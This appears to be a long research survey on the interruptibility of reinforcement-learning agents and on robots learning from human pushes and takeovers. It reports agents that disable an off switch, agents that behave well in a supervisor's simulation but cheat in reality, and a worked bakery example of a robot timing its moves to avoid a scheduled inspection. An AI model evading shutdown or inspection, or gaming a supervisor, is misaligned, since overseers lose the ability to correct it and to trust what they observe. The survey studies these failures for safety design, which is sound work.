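All this depends on which action the log records. If it records "carry" when the rain forced a halt, Q-learning will average the ones and zeros, value carrying at 0.5, and keep the robot inside too.

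### What the theorems require

The formal definition describes an interruption scheme by three things: a function I that determines, from the history h so far, whether to call for an interruption; the interruption policy π_INT; and a probability θ that the agent obeys the call. The agent then behaves according to

INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h),

where π is its own policy. To test π, take any situation that the interrupted agent has reached. Compare what π would earn from there on, if nobody ever interrupted again, with the most that any policy could earn. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 over time in such a way that this shortfall still vanishes. In a weaker version, only the average shortfall over time has to vanish.

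Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the stronger version under several conditions. The world must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and rewards must be bounded. The learning rate α must shrink, but slowly enough that the agent doesn't stop learning too early. The agent's own policy must settle on the actions it rates best, while the interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary Sarsa can fail even the weaker version. In a counterexample with two states, the agent can collect 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where interruptions reduce its reward, and Sarsa learns to take the 0.9.

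If people always press the button in a certain state, and every press works, the agent never gets to act there. It then can't meet the requirement to try everything, or learn what its own actions are worth in that state. So θ, which is the probability that a press takes effect and not how often people press, has to stay below 1 during learning. This means the agent must sometimes ignore a press.

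In one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and a button press fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. The probability of both is proportional to 1/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. With c′ = 1, one press in ten fails on the hundredth visit and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows learning. Such failures are hard to accept in an emergency stop, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the failure rate could fall faster.

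Constant overrides can also hinder learning in practice. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a safety controller that took over completely when it judged this necessary. The takeovers became rarer at first, but then learning stalled and they kept recurring. According to the paper, this was probably because the learner extrapolated badly in situations where it rarely got to act.

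### Can the designers just delete the interrupted trips?

In the warehouse, the designers can safely delete the interrupted trips, because only the dry trips would remain and each is worth 1. But the short post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where deletion misleads the agent. Ignoring discounting, the first of two routes gives a reward of 1/2. The second leads to either a good ending or a bad one, and its average reward is 1/3. Someone interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad ending, and the designers delete those runs. The remaining runs on the second route all have a reward of 2/3, so the agent switches to it and gets interrupted more often than before.

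The two cases differ because rain is unrelated to how well the trip would have gone, whereas the interruptions in the post coincide with the bad ending. Evaluative interventions tend to be like those in the post. If the owner stops the robot only when it is about to drop something, deleting the interrupted trips leaves a log of flawless ones.

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) worked out when deletion is legitimate if several agents are learning at once. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that braking would be dangerous. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate from Adam's interruptions, even though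 Bob has never interrupted it himself. On a snowy day, Adam then can't brake when he needs to.

This can happen even with Q-learning. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 on 10% of turns. The first agent therefore earns a reward on 10% of the turns when it plays 0. If interruptions then force the second agent to play 1 on half of all turns, the first agent's success rate with 0 falls to 5%, and it can't tell why. Agents that see each other's actions don't have this problem, because they can attribute the missing reward to the mismatch.

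For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal after each step that indicates whether any agent was interrupted, and the agents discard the steps with interruptions. They prove that this removes the influence of interruptions on each update. The proof assumes that, once the state and the action are known, interruptions are unrelated to the outcome of a step. That assumption fails when a person stops a robot because she has noticed something it can't see, and she may be the person the robot most needs to learn from.

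### Testing the algorithms

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small simulated warehouse laid out as a grid. The agent has to pass through a narrow corridor, where it often needs to be switched off so that it doesn't collide with workers. On one square it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can instead take a longer path over a button that disables the interruptions. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so its average reward is higher if it presses the button.

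Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps. A2C, which learns from the behaviour it is following, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But they had to modify Rainbow so that it updated on the action the interruption forced, rather than the one it had proposed. They also switched off a standard feature that adds up the rewards of several real steps before estimating the later ones. In another of their tests, that feature made the algorithm respond to changes in its own actions. It would bring back the bias in the warehouse too, because over two real steps a trip cut short by rain earns 0 whatever the robot might have done outside.

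Langlois and Everitt generalised the problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). In their model, a function gives the probability that each action happens, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This covers interruptions, worn motors, and a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. The four algorithms they compared include Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa, which uses the actions that actually happened, and an evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a policy and keeps those that get more reward.

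They reused the off-switch test and another from Leike and colleagues, in which the agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then often moves in random directions. They also built a test with a flaw in the reward function. The agent can do a task properly for a reward of 2 or exploit the flaw for a reward of 3. A supervisor first simulates the agent's policy, and if the agent cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. The agent can also choose to work only in simulation, where cheating earns 1 and nobody stops it.

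| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Response to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Cheats openly and gets stopped |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Cheats openly and gets stopped |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Works in simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves in simulation, cheats in reality |

Leike and colleagues had explained their results by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt show that the deciding factor is instead whether the algorithm's objective takes the modifications into account. Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy, yet it still behaves like Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategy is one such method, and in its ordinary form it is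 not safely interruptible.

None of the four handles both the switch and the whisky correctly. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone but doesn't account for how drinking affects its actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get both right by choosing how to represent each kind of change. Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky if the log records the agent's intended move and the stumble is treated as part of the environment, and it ignores a shutdown that is logged as a modified action. Designers have to know which changes the agent should learn from and which it should ignore, and they can make this choice only when the change depends on what the agent would do in its present state, rather than on its policy as a whole.

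### What a robot loses by ignoring interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the owner has written a correct reward function, so a stop gives the robot no new information about its task, whereas in the off-switch game the robot uses the stop to learn what the owner wants. But if the reward counts the boxes that arrive and not their condition, a Q-learning robot that the owner stops for crushing boxes will crush more of them the next morning, much as the hedge trimmer that ranks obedience above its task would keep ruining hedges.

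Langlois and Everitt say the algorithms that cheated openly are arguably preferable to the others, despite earning less, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But she then has to fix the reward function, because the agent won't correct itself no matter how often she stops it.

Many robotics researchers want their systems to learn from takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, including Sirius, which treats a takeover as a correction and as evidence of how far people trust the robot, and HIL-SERL, which stores people's corrections as demonstrations. A robot that ignored every takeover would lose this information. It may also remain unreliable in the states that trigger the most interventions. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) warns of this risk and shows that overridden steps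 contribute nothing to the updates of a common family of algorithms.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried something in between in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They simulated a drone that uses a memory of its observations to avoid other aircraft. When a pilot or safety system temporarily takes over, the drone must then resume with a memory of manoeuvres it didn't choose. In their tests, this made collisions more likely. They added a flag that tells the drone when its last action was overridden, and they didn't directly credit or blame it for proposed actions that weren't carried out. The best version had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a drone with ordinary memory, and flew just as well when there were no interruptions.

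The flag doesn't include the reason for an override, so a cautious pilot, a lost radio link and a hostile takeover all set it in the same way. The training method wouldn't fix the warehouse robot's problem either. Rewards from the overridden steps still affect the value of earlier actions, so the robot would still assign a lower value to going outside because of what happened in the rain. Conrad and colleagues avoid this during training by starting the overrides at random times, whatever the drone is doing.

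Ignoring interruptions can be wrong even when they are purely procedural. As long as it rains half the time and someone always carries the robot inside, a robot that ignores the shutdowns earns 0.5 per unit of work, less than the 0.6 it would earn by staying in to sort. If it could see the weather from the door, it could go out on dry days and sort on wet ones, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Safe interruptibility rules this out because it requires the robot to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this difficulty in the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The robot shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should arrange its work so that little goes wrong, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

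A weather record would have identified the rain shutdowns, and labeling each stop with its reason would identify other kinds of stops too. Designers could then make Langlois and Everitt's choice separately for each intervention, recording rain as a modified action and an objection as a consequence of what the robot did. They would still have to give the objection a negative reward, or the robot would learn only that it had lost some time. Mislabeling an objection as a procedural stop would do more damage than leaving it unlabeled, because the robot would ignore the objection completely.

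The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities treats interruptibility as a property of the whole system around an agent. Its companion report on AI agents says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop and include intermediate steps, such as slowing or isolating the agent before shutting it down. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. With such controls, a stop works whatever the agent has learned, and nobody has to let some button presses fail during training. But a tamper-proof button would not have got the warehouse robot to go outside again, because the robot had never tampered with its button. It stayed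 inside, where nobody had any reason to press it.

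## A robot arm pushed on purpose or by accident

A push on a robot arm has a strength, a direction and a location, so a robot can learn far more from it than from a press of an off switch. Robotics researchers use this information to work out what a person wants changed. But people also bump into robot arms, lean on them and move them aside to wipe the table. A robot that treats all such contact as an expression of preference will change how it works for no good reason.

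Many methods for learning from pushes exclude these cases by assumption. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) states the usual assumption that people make the effort to push because they know a better way to do the task. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in two main ways, by having the robot estimate how well it understands a push and by distinguishing deliberate contact from accidental contact.

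### From a push to a preference

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. It holds the cup too high, and its owner pushes it down. In the method that Bobu and colleagues build on, designers give the robot a short list of features, which are measurable aspects of a movement, such as the cup's distance from the table added up along the path. Each feature has a weight θ, and the robot plans the path with the lowest cost:

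cost = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights. When it feels a push, it bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as an estimate of what the person wants. It then updates the weights:

new θ = old θ − α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path),

where α sets how much one push can change. The owner's push brought the cup closer to the table, so the weight on distance goes up. The robot replans and carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip.

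This rule changes the weights whatever the reason for the push. An owner who twists the arm to level a tilting cup will probably also raise or lower the cup a little. If the robot has no feature for tilt, it will adjust its weight for height as if she had wanted that change. When Bobu and colleagues tried such a case, the robot learned a preference that the person didn't have, and its path began to oscillate. Someone bumping the arm by accident could have the same effect.

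### Estimating confidence along with the weights

Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer the weights and its confidence together. They measure confidence with β, the parameter in the Boltzmann model that usually represents how reliably people choose better options. If a push looks like a poor choice under every possible set of weights, β comes out low, which they take as a sign that the person cares about something missing from the list.

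When a person demonstrates a whole task by guiding the arm through it, the robot can calculate this almost directly. It pairs each of 19 sets of weights with nine values of β and compares the demonstration with 1,500 sample paths. If one set of weights explains the demonstration well, most of the probability goes to that set with a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the sets at the lowest values of β, and the robot learns almost nothing about the weights.

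That calculation is too slow to run during a push, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot first finds the weakest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. Its confidence is then

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the weakest equivalent, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ represents how much people want to avoid effort. The more effort the person appears to have wasted, the lower the confidence.

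As a simplified example, suppose height is the only feature and only the vertical part of a push affects it. A push of 10 newtons down and 2 sideways wastes 2² = 4 units of squared effort. A push of 2 newtons down and 10 sideways wastes 10² = 100, so the robot's confidence is 25 times lower than for the first push.

The robot converts its confidence into a probability that a listed feature explains the push, using earlier pushes for which the right answer was known because the researchers had told people what to correct. It then scales the update to the weights by that probability, from no update at zero to the full update at one.

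### Tests with people

In the first case study, 12 people guided an arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence stayed low.

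The researchers then changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

Another 12 people each made single corrections to a moving arm. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when the correction concerned a feature it knew about. The other corrections still noticeably changed the features it knew about, so a robot that treated every push as informative would have learned from them.

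The main user study had 12 participants aged 18 to 30, ten of them with a technical background. Each participant used two robots, one that always learned in full and one that estimated its confidence, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path they should teach so that everyone had the same goal.

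When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence got significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly on either measure. The robot's caution therefore seems to have done little harm, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small effect.

Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot, such as corrections that they later had to undo (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot without a feature for tilt can't learn to keep a cup level, even if it avoids learning something false.

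### When an irrelevant push fits

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a push meant to correct something the robot has no feature for may still roughly fit one of its hypotheses. The robot then wrongly treats the mismatch as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the range of hypotheses grows. They suggest using a large and varied set of inputs, since a single wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain all of them.

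If accidental bumps come equally from every direction, about 6% fall within 20 degrees of vertical, and the robot could mistake these for efficient corrections to height. With three features that respond to perpendicular directions, the figure rises to 18%. Mehta and Losey's robot needs no list of features, because it trains a neural network to score the person's input above similar alternatives. This lets people teach it tasks that its designers didn't foresee, but such a flexible network can probably also fit a reward to almost any bump.

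Low confidence is ambiguous too, because the robot may have it both when its owner pushes the cup away from her body and when a child falls against the arm. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what the person meant, while an assistive robot could ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring the push is right when the child falls, but it also means ignoring the owner's objection. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act, and the child didn't choose to push the arm.

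### Was the contact deliberate?

The second approach uses the physical differences between deliberate and accidental contact. *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly* describes earlier methods based on how quickly the torque, or turning force, changes at the robot's joints, or on the frequencies in the signal. Engineers often have to set thresholds for these methods by hand. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, instead trained neural networks to distinguish the two kinds of contact.

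Lippi and colleagues used a Kinova arm with seven joints and torque sensors, and a Kinect depth camera that tracked the person's body to find the point of contact. The robot first has to distinguish a person's touch from the forces produced by its own work, such as wiping a table. To do this, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of several bell curves, to force data from five runs of each such task without human contact. The robot subtracts the forces the model predicts from those it measures and attributes the rest to a person.

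Two recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step and retain information from earlier steps, then analyse the remainder. One detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the other classifies the touch as intentional or accidental. Both receive only the strength of the contact over time, not its direction. The second network learned from about five minutes of contact data, all from one person.

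Its results depended on who was touching the robot:

| | Person in the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional samples classified correctly | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Accidental samples classified correctly | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| All samples classified correctly | about 89% | about 82% |

The network therefore misclassified about a third of the accidental samples from new people as intentional. Each sample covers a fiftieth of a second, and Lippi and colleagues attribute errors partly to the network needing several samples to classify a contact. In one demonstration, it recognised a deliberate push in under a second.

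Their robot uses the result to choose a reaction, not to learn preferences. After accidental contact, it moves away from the person. If someone deliberately pushes the gripper, the robot yields, because Lippi and colleagues assume the person wants to correct the task. If someone deliberately pushes another part of the arm, the robot changes its posture while the gripper keeps working.

The same classifier could filter contacts before a robot learns from them. Suppose that 20% of contacts are accidental and that the rates for new people hold for whole contacts. The filter would pass deliberate pushes making up 71% of all contacts (0.8 × 0.888) and accidents making up 7% (0.2 × 0.343). Accidents would make up about 9% of what the robot learns from instead of 20%, but the filter would also discard 11% of the deliberate pushes.

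### Newer classifiers

*Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (2025), a separate project from the Human Robot Collaboration LAB at Hanyang University, also distinguishes deliberate interaction from collisions, but it uses a collection of decision trees. These analyse joint position, velocity and torque over windows of about 200 milliseconds.

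Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, classified what a robot had touched. In live tests, their best model distinguished a dummy human arm, a plastic tube and an aluminium bar with 91% accuracy. A robot with this ability could avoid learning from a collision with a trolley. But Hehli and colleagues treat determining whether a contact was intentional as a separate step.

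Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) give the most detailed interpretation of a push in *TATIC*. Their system sorts brief pushes into five requests: move this way, keep more distance, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. They recorded 500 interactions with a seven-joint arm, with contacts lasting half a second to two seconds. On test data the system achieved an average F1 score of 0.904, where 1 would mean no missed requests and no false ones. When they rearranged the workspace, the score fell only to 0.871.

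Much of this accuracy came from information about the task. With only the robot's speed and the strength and direction of the push, the score was 0.583. It rose as Song and colleagues added the distance to the edge of the workspace, how well the push lined up with possible goals, whether the next step of the task was ambiguous, and where on the arm the contact occurred. Lippi and colleagues' networks had none of this context, but the two systems' scores aren't comparable because they use different categories.

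Yet TATIC has no category for accidents, so it would handle an accidental bump worse than the 2021 system. It classifies any contact strong enough to detect as one of the five requests. Song and colleagues list this fixed vocabulary among their system's limitations.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

A robot can consider when a push came as well as the push itself. Wang and colleagues analysed this timing in data from 120 people, each of whom spent an hour supervising an arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a matching hole. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for successful attempts, but the arm followed preset paths and everyone received the full bonus. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

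Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict, from seven features of the arm's motion, whether and when someone would step in. It did better than a model that used only the path's efficiency, the usual basis for the Boltzmann model in this kind of task. No single feature was decisive. Wang and colleagues tested four sets of corrections, which differed in how late a correction could come. Removing efficiency made predictions worse for three of the sets, and removing a measure of whether the arm was heading straight for its goal made them worse for two. Removing the distance to the goal often improved predictions. People apparently responded more to how the arm was moving than to how far it still had to go.

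They then tested whether timing helps a robot infer where the person wants the block to go. Adding timing to the position and direction of the person's first movement improved the estimate, but only when they left out corrections from the last tenth of the arm's path. With those included, timing made the estimate worse. Timing added nothing once the correction was over, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the goal.

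Timing might also help to identify procedural pushes, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. Suppose there is a 1% chance each second that someone pushes the arm for an inspection, however well it is working. If the arm is moving smoothly and the model predicts a 0.5% chance of a correction, a push has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%, chance of being a correction. If the arm is heading for the wrong hole and the model predicts a 20% chance of a correction, that rises to 20 / (20 + 1), or 95%.

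These predictions would reflect the habits of the people in the data. The group had earlier found, in the same 120 participants, that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems competent. The unnecessary corrections may have been evaluative, if participants wrongly expected the arm to miss, or precautionary, since the promised bonus gave them a reason to step in just in case. A model trained on such data predicts when people will intervene, not whether the robot needed help, and its seven features don't include how competent the person believes the robot to be.

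### The inspector's push

None of these studies included a deliberate push made for a procedural reason. Suppose a service engineer presses down on the coffee-carrying arm once a year to check that it gives way. The methods would probably treat her push, and two others, as follows:

| Contact | Estimated confidence | Contact classifier | Timing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by bumps the arm | Ignores it, unless it happens to fit a feature | Often identifies it as accidental | Could flag it if the arm was moving well |
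| The engineer presses the arm down | Interprets it as a wish for a lower cup | Labels it intentional | Could flag it if the arm was moving well |
| The owner pushes the cup away from her body, and the robot has no feature for this | Wrongly ignores it | Correctly keeps it | Keeps it if the motion looked wrong |

A contact classifier detects whether someone meant to touch the arm, so it would classify the engineer's push as intentional. Combining it with estimated confidence wouldn't help, because her push is also an efficient way to lower the cup. A robot that asks for clarification only when its confidence is low would not ask her anything and would start carrying coffee closer to the table. A service mode that turns off learning would prevent this, if the engineer remembered to switch it on before touching the arm.

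## Robots that treat every human takeover as a penalty

The simplest way for a robot to learn from a human takeover is to treat it as a penalty and avoid whatever led up to it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains robots this way and needs no other measure of success. The method works well when people take over because the robot is doing badly. But an inspector who takes the controls every morning leads to the same penalty, and the effect on the robot's behaviour depends on where and when she does so.

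### Learning from the moment of the takeover

Most earlier methods train the robot to imitate what the person did after taking over. In HG-DAgger, a widely used version, the person decides when to step in. Imitation works less well when people correct the robot badly, and Luo and colleagues point out that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, and a car that copies her learns to brake hard instead of learning to avoid such situations.

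RLIF ignores how good the correction was. When a person takes over, the step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The person may keep control for a few steps. The person's steps and the robot's all go into one store of experience, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on them. The algorithm also lowers the value of states that lead to a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid trouble early. Q-learning ignored the shutdowns in the rain, but it would learn from the takeovers here because they are part of the reward.

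The method assumes that people are more likely to take over when the robot acts badly. In the formal version, a supervisor takes over with probability β if her own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Luo and colleagues suggest a β of about 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance at each step that she takes over for no good reason.

They then prove a limit on how far the trained robot can fall short of the best possible behaviour. The supervisor acts on one policy and may judge by a better one. The robot's shortfall is at most that of the better of these two policies, plus an amount that grows with the supervisor's tolerance δ, how often the robot departs from her policies, and how far ahead it looks. For imitation, the same analysis gives a limit that depends only on the policy she acts on. Someone who recognises good work but can't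 do it herself can therefore still train a good robot. The proof requires β to be above 0.5 and assumes that groundless takeovers are equally likely everywhere.

### Takeovers at random

Luo and colleagues tested the assumption in simulation by comparing two conditions. The simulated supervisor took over when the robot's action looked poor in the value-based condition, and at random moments in the random condition. The three tasks were turning a pen in a robotic hand, making a two-legged walker move forward, and making a hopper move forward. The scores below are averages over three levels of skill in the supervisor's own actions. The pen score is a success rate in percent, and a score of 100 on the other tasks matches a reference expert.

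| Task | Value-based takeovers | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 |

Random takeovers are a fair model of spot checks that could come at any moment, whatever the robot is doing, but not of inspections with a fixed time or place. They also replaced the supervisor's judgement, whereas a real procedure runs alongside it. No condition added an inspection routine to an attentive supervisor. The value-based condition comes closest because it included a small chance of a groundless takeover, but that chance was the same at every step.

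Robots given random penalties could still learn from two other sources. Each robot started with recordings of expert behaviour, 10 runs for the walker and 50 for each of the other tasks, all with a reward of 0 at every step. The simulated supervisor also kept control for several steps after each random takeover, and nobody could take over from her. Expert behaviour therefore looked free of penalties, which gave the robot an incentive to copy it. The walker results fit this explanation. Robots trained on random takeovers scored 106.5, 75.6 and 19.1 under supervisors who scored about 110, 70 and 20. With value-based takeovers, robots scored about 100 or more under all three supervisors. The hopper fits the explanation less well, since with random takeovers it scored 75.1 under a supervisor who scored about 15.

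Poor judgement about when to step in hurt training more than poor corrections did. On the walker, a robot trained by a supervisor with weak skills and good judgement scored 102.9, while training by a supervisor with strong skills and the worst judgement produced an average score of 78.9, with very uneven results.

The method also worked with a real arm and a human operator. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse, and every touch penalized the robot's previous step. An accidental touch would have brought the same penalty.

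### Why spot checks only add noise

Suppose that procedural takeovers happen at every step with the same probability q, whatever the robot is doing and wherever it is. Each costs the robot 1. With a discount factor γ, the expected cost over an unlimited future is

q + γq + γ²q + … = q / (1 − γ).

If q is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the total penalty is 1. It is the same under every policy, so spot checks don't change which policy is best.

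This calculation adds the penalties for spot checks to those for objections. If both can fall on the same step, the robot receives only one penalty when they do. An action that people object to with probability b then leads to a takeover with probability q + (1 − q)b. This multiplies the differences between actions by 1 − q, which makes them smaller but keeps the actions in the same order.

The robot does need more data when some takeovers are spot checks. Suppose people object to one way of gripping a tray 5% of the time and to another 1% of the time. Spot checks on 10% of steps raise the takeover rates to 14.5% and 10.9%. The robot then needs nearly five times as many trials to tell the two grips apart with the same confidence.

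The result also requires a task that never ends or always lasts the same amount of time. If the robot can stop early, it can avoid some penalties. With the same q and γ, ten more steps of work add 0.65 in expected penalties and endless work adds 1, so the robot has a reason to rush the job or abandon it.

### An inspection at one station

A procedure tied to a place is much more harmful. Imagine a bakery robot that can move trays at the oven or at the counter. Staff object to its work in 2% of the hours it spends at the oven and in 5% of those it spends at the counter, so it should work at the oven. An inspector then starts testing the robot's gripper for one hour in ten, but only at the oven. For simplicity, suppose that inspections and objections never fall in the same hour, that each costs the robot 1 in that hour, and that γ is 0.9. The robot's expected returns are:

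| Takeovers | Always at the oven | Always at the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Objections only | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Objections, and inspections at both stations | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Objections, and inspections at the oven only | −1.2 | −0.5 |

When both stations have inspections, the oven still leads by 0.3. When only the oven has them, the robot chooses the counter, where staff object to its work two and a half times as often as at the oven. More data only makes the robot more confident in that choice, as with the bank's rule on large transfers.

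A procedure tied to a time has a similar effect. If the inspector always comes to the oven at nine and the robot can read a clock, it can learn to move to the counter just before nine and go back to the oven at ten. This robot does better work than one that stays at the counter all day, but nobody ever inspects it.

The example assumes that the inspector returns control at once and leaves the robot where she found it, but she might drive the arm through test movements for several minutes. Her steps would carry no penalty, like the simulated supervisor's in RLIF, so the robot might also learn to imitate the test. Spot checks can then change what the robot does even if they are evenly spread. Where the inspector leaves the robot also matters, because a convenient position may spare it later penalties.

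### A sidewalk robot with three reasons to stop

An earlier robot learned successfully from takeovers because its designers had kept procedural ones out. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person with a remote control walked behind a small wheeled robot on city sidewalks. The person disengaged the robot (switched off its autonomy) in three situations: when it hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway. They then put it back on the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again.

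A neural network learned to predict, from the current camera image and a list of planned steering movements, how likely a human was to be in control at each point ahead. The robot compared many such plans and followed the one with the lowest predicted likelihood of human control. Nobody told the robot to stay on the sidewalk; according to Kahn and colleagues, the disengagements specified the task.

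The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and contained 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a robot trained by imitation. Further training on data from a separate 1.3-kilometre stretch raised its average there from 101.2 to 218.3 metres.

A delivery company's log would contain more than three kinds of stop. If staff always changed batteries at the same corner, the network would correctly predict a disengagement there, and the robot would avoid the corner when it could. The training procedure might strengthen this effect. Kahn and colleagues had half of the sequences in each training batch end in a disengagement, so that the network would train on enough of these rare events. This sampling would also make battery changes more frequent in the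 training batches.

### Modelling the person who takes over

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the fixed penalty with a model of the supervisor's decision. They illustrate it with a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. People are likely to step in if they expect it to hit the jar, and less likely if the jar is plastic. In the model,

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − value she expects from the robot − c),

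where c is the effort of taking over and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The robot also learns from the moments when nobody steps in, because these suggest that its behaviour was good enough.

After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, a real arm using the method fitted a block into a box 80% of the time. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

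The formula has no term for inspections. Suppose c is 2 and the person expects the robot to act as well as she would. The model then predicts a takeover on 2.3% of steps. If inspections also cause takeovers on 10% of steps, the actual rate is about 12%. Fitting the model to that rate gives an estimate that the person's action is about 0.83 better than the one she expects from the robot, when the true difference is zero.

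Korkmaz and Bıyık train one network to represent good behaviour and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. Mistaking inspections for corrections may distort either one. If it distorts the second, the model wrongly represents the inspector as expecting the robot to do badly. This is harmless, because Korkmaz and Bıyık discard that network after training. If it distorts the first, the robot changes how it works. Designers could add a separate probability of procedural takeovers that varies by place, but the takeovers alone wouldn't show whether people inspect the robot more often at the oven or the robot works worse there.

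### What people do when they take over

A study from November 2026 found evidence against two of the assumptions behind these methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who had found that people step in when a robot's progress stalls, tested how well different models predicted real takeovers. When a model like RLIF's, which predicts a takeover if the robot's current action is poor, predicted one, it was right 11.4% of the time, compared with 8.4% for random guesses at the true takeover rate. A model based on recent progress was right 17.5% of the time. Participants were supposed to step in only when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the timing of takeovers was hard to predict even without procedural ones.

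The corrections were unreliable too. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. About 30% of the stretches under human control took the robot further from its goal. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the available steps.

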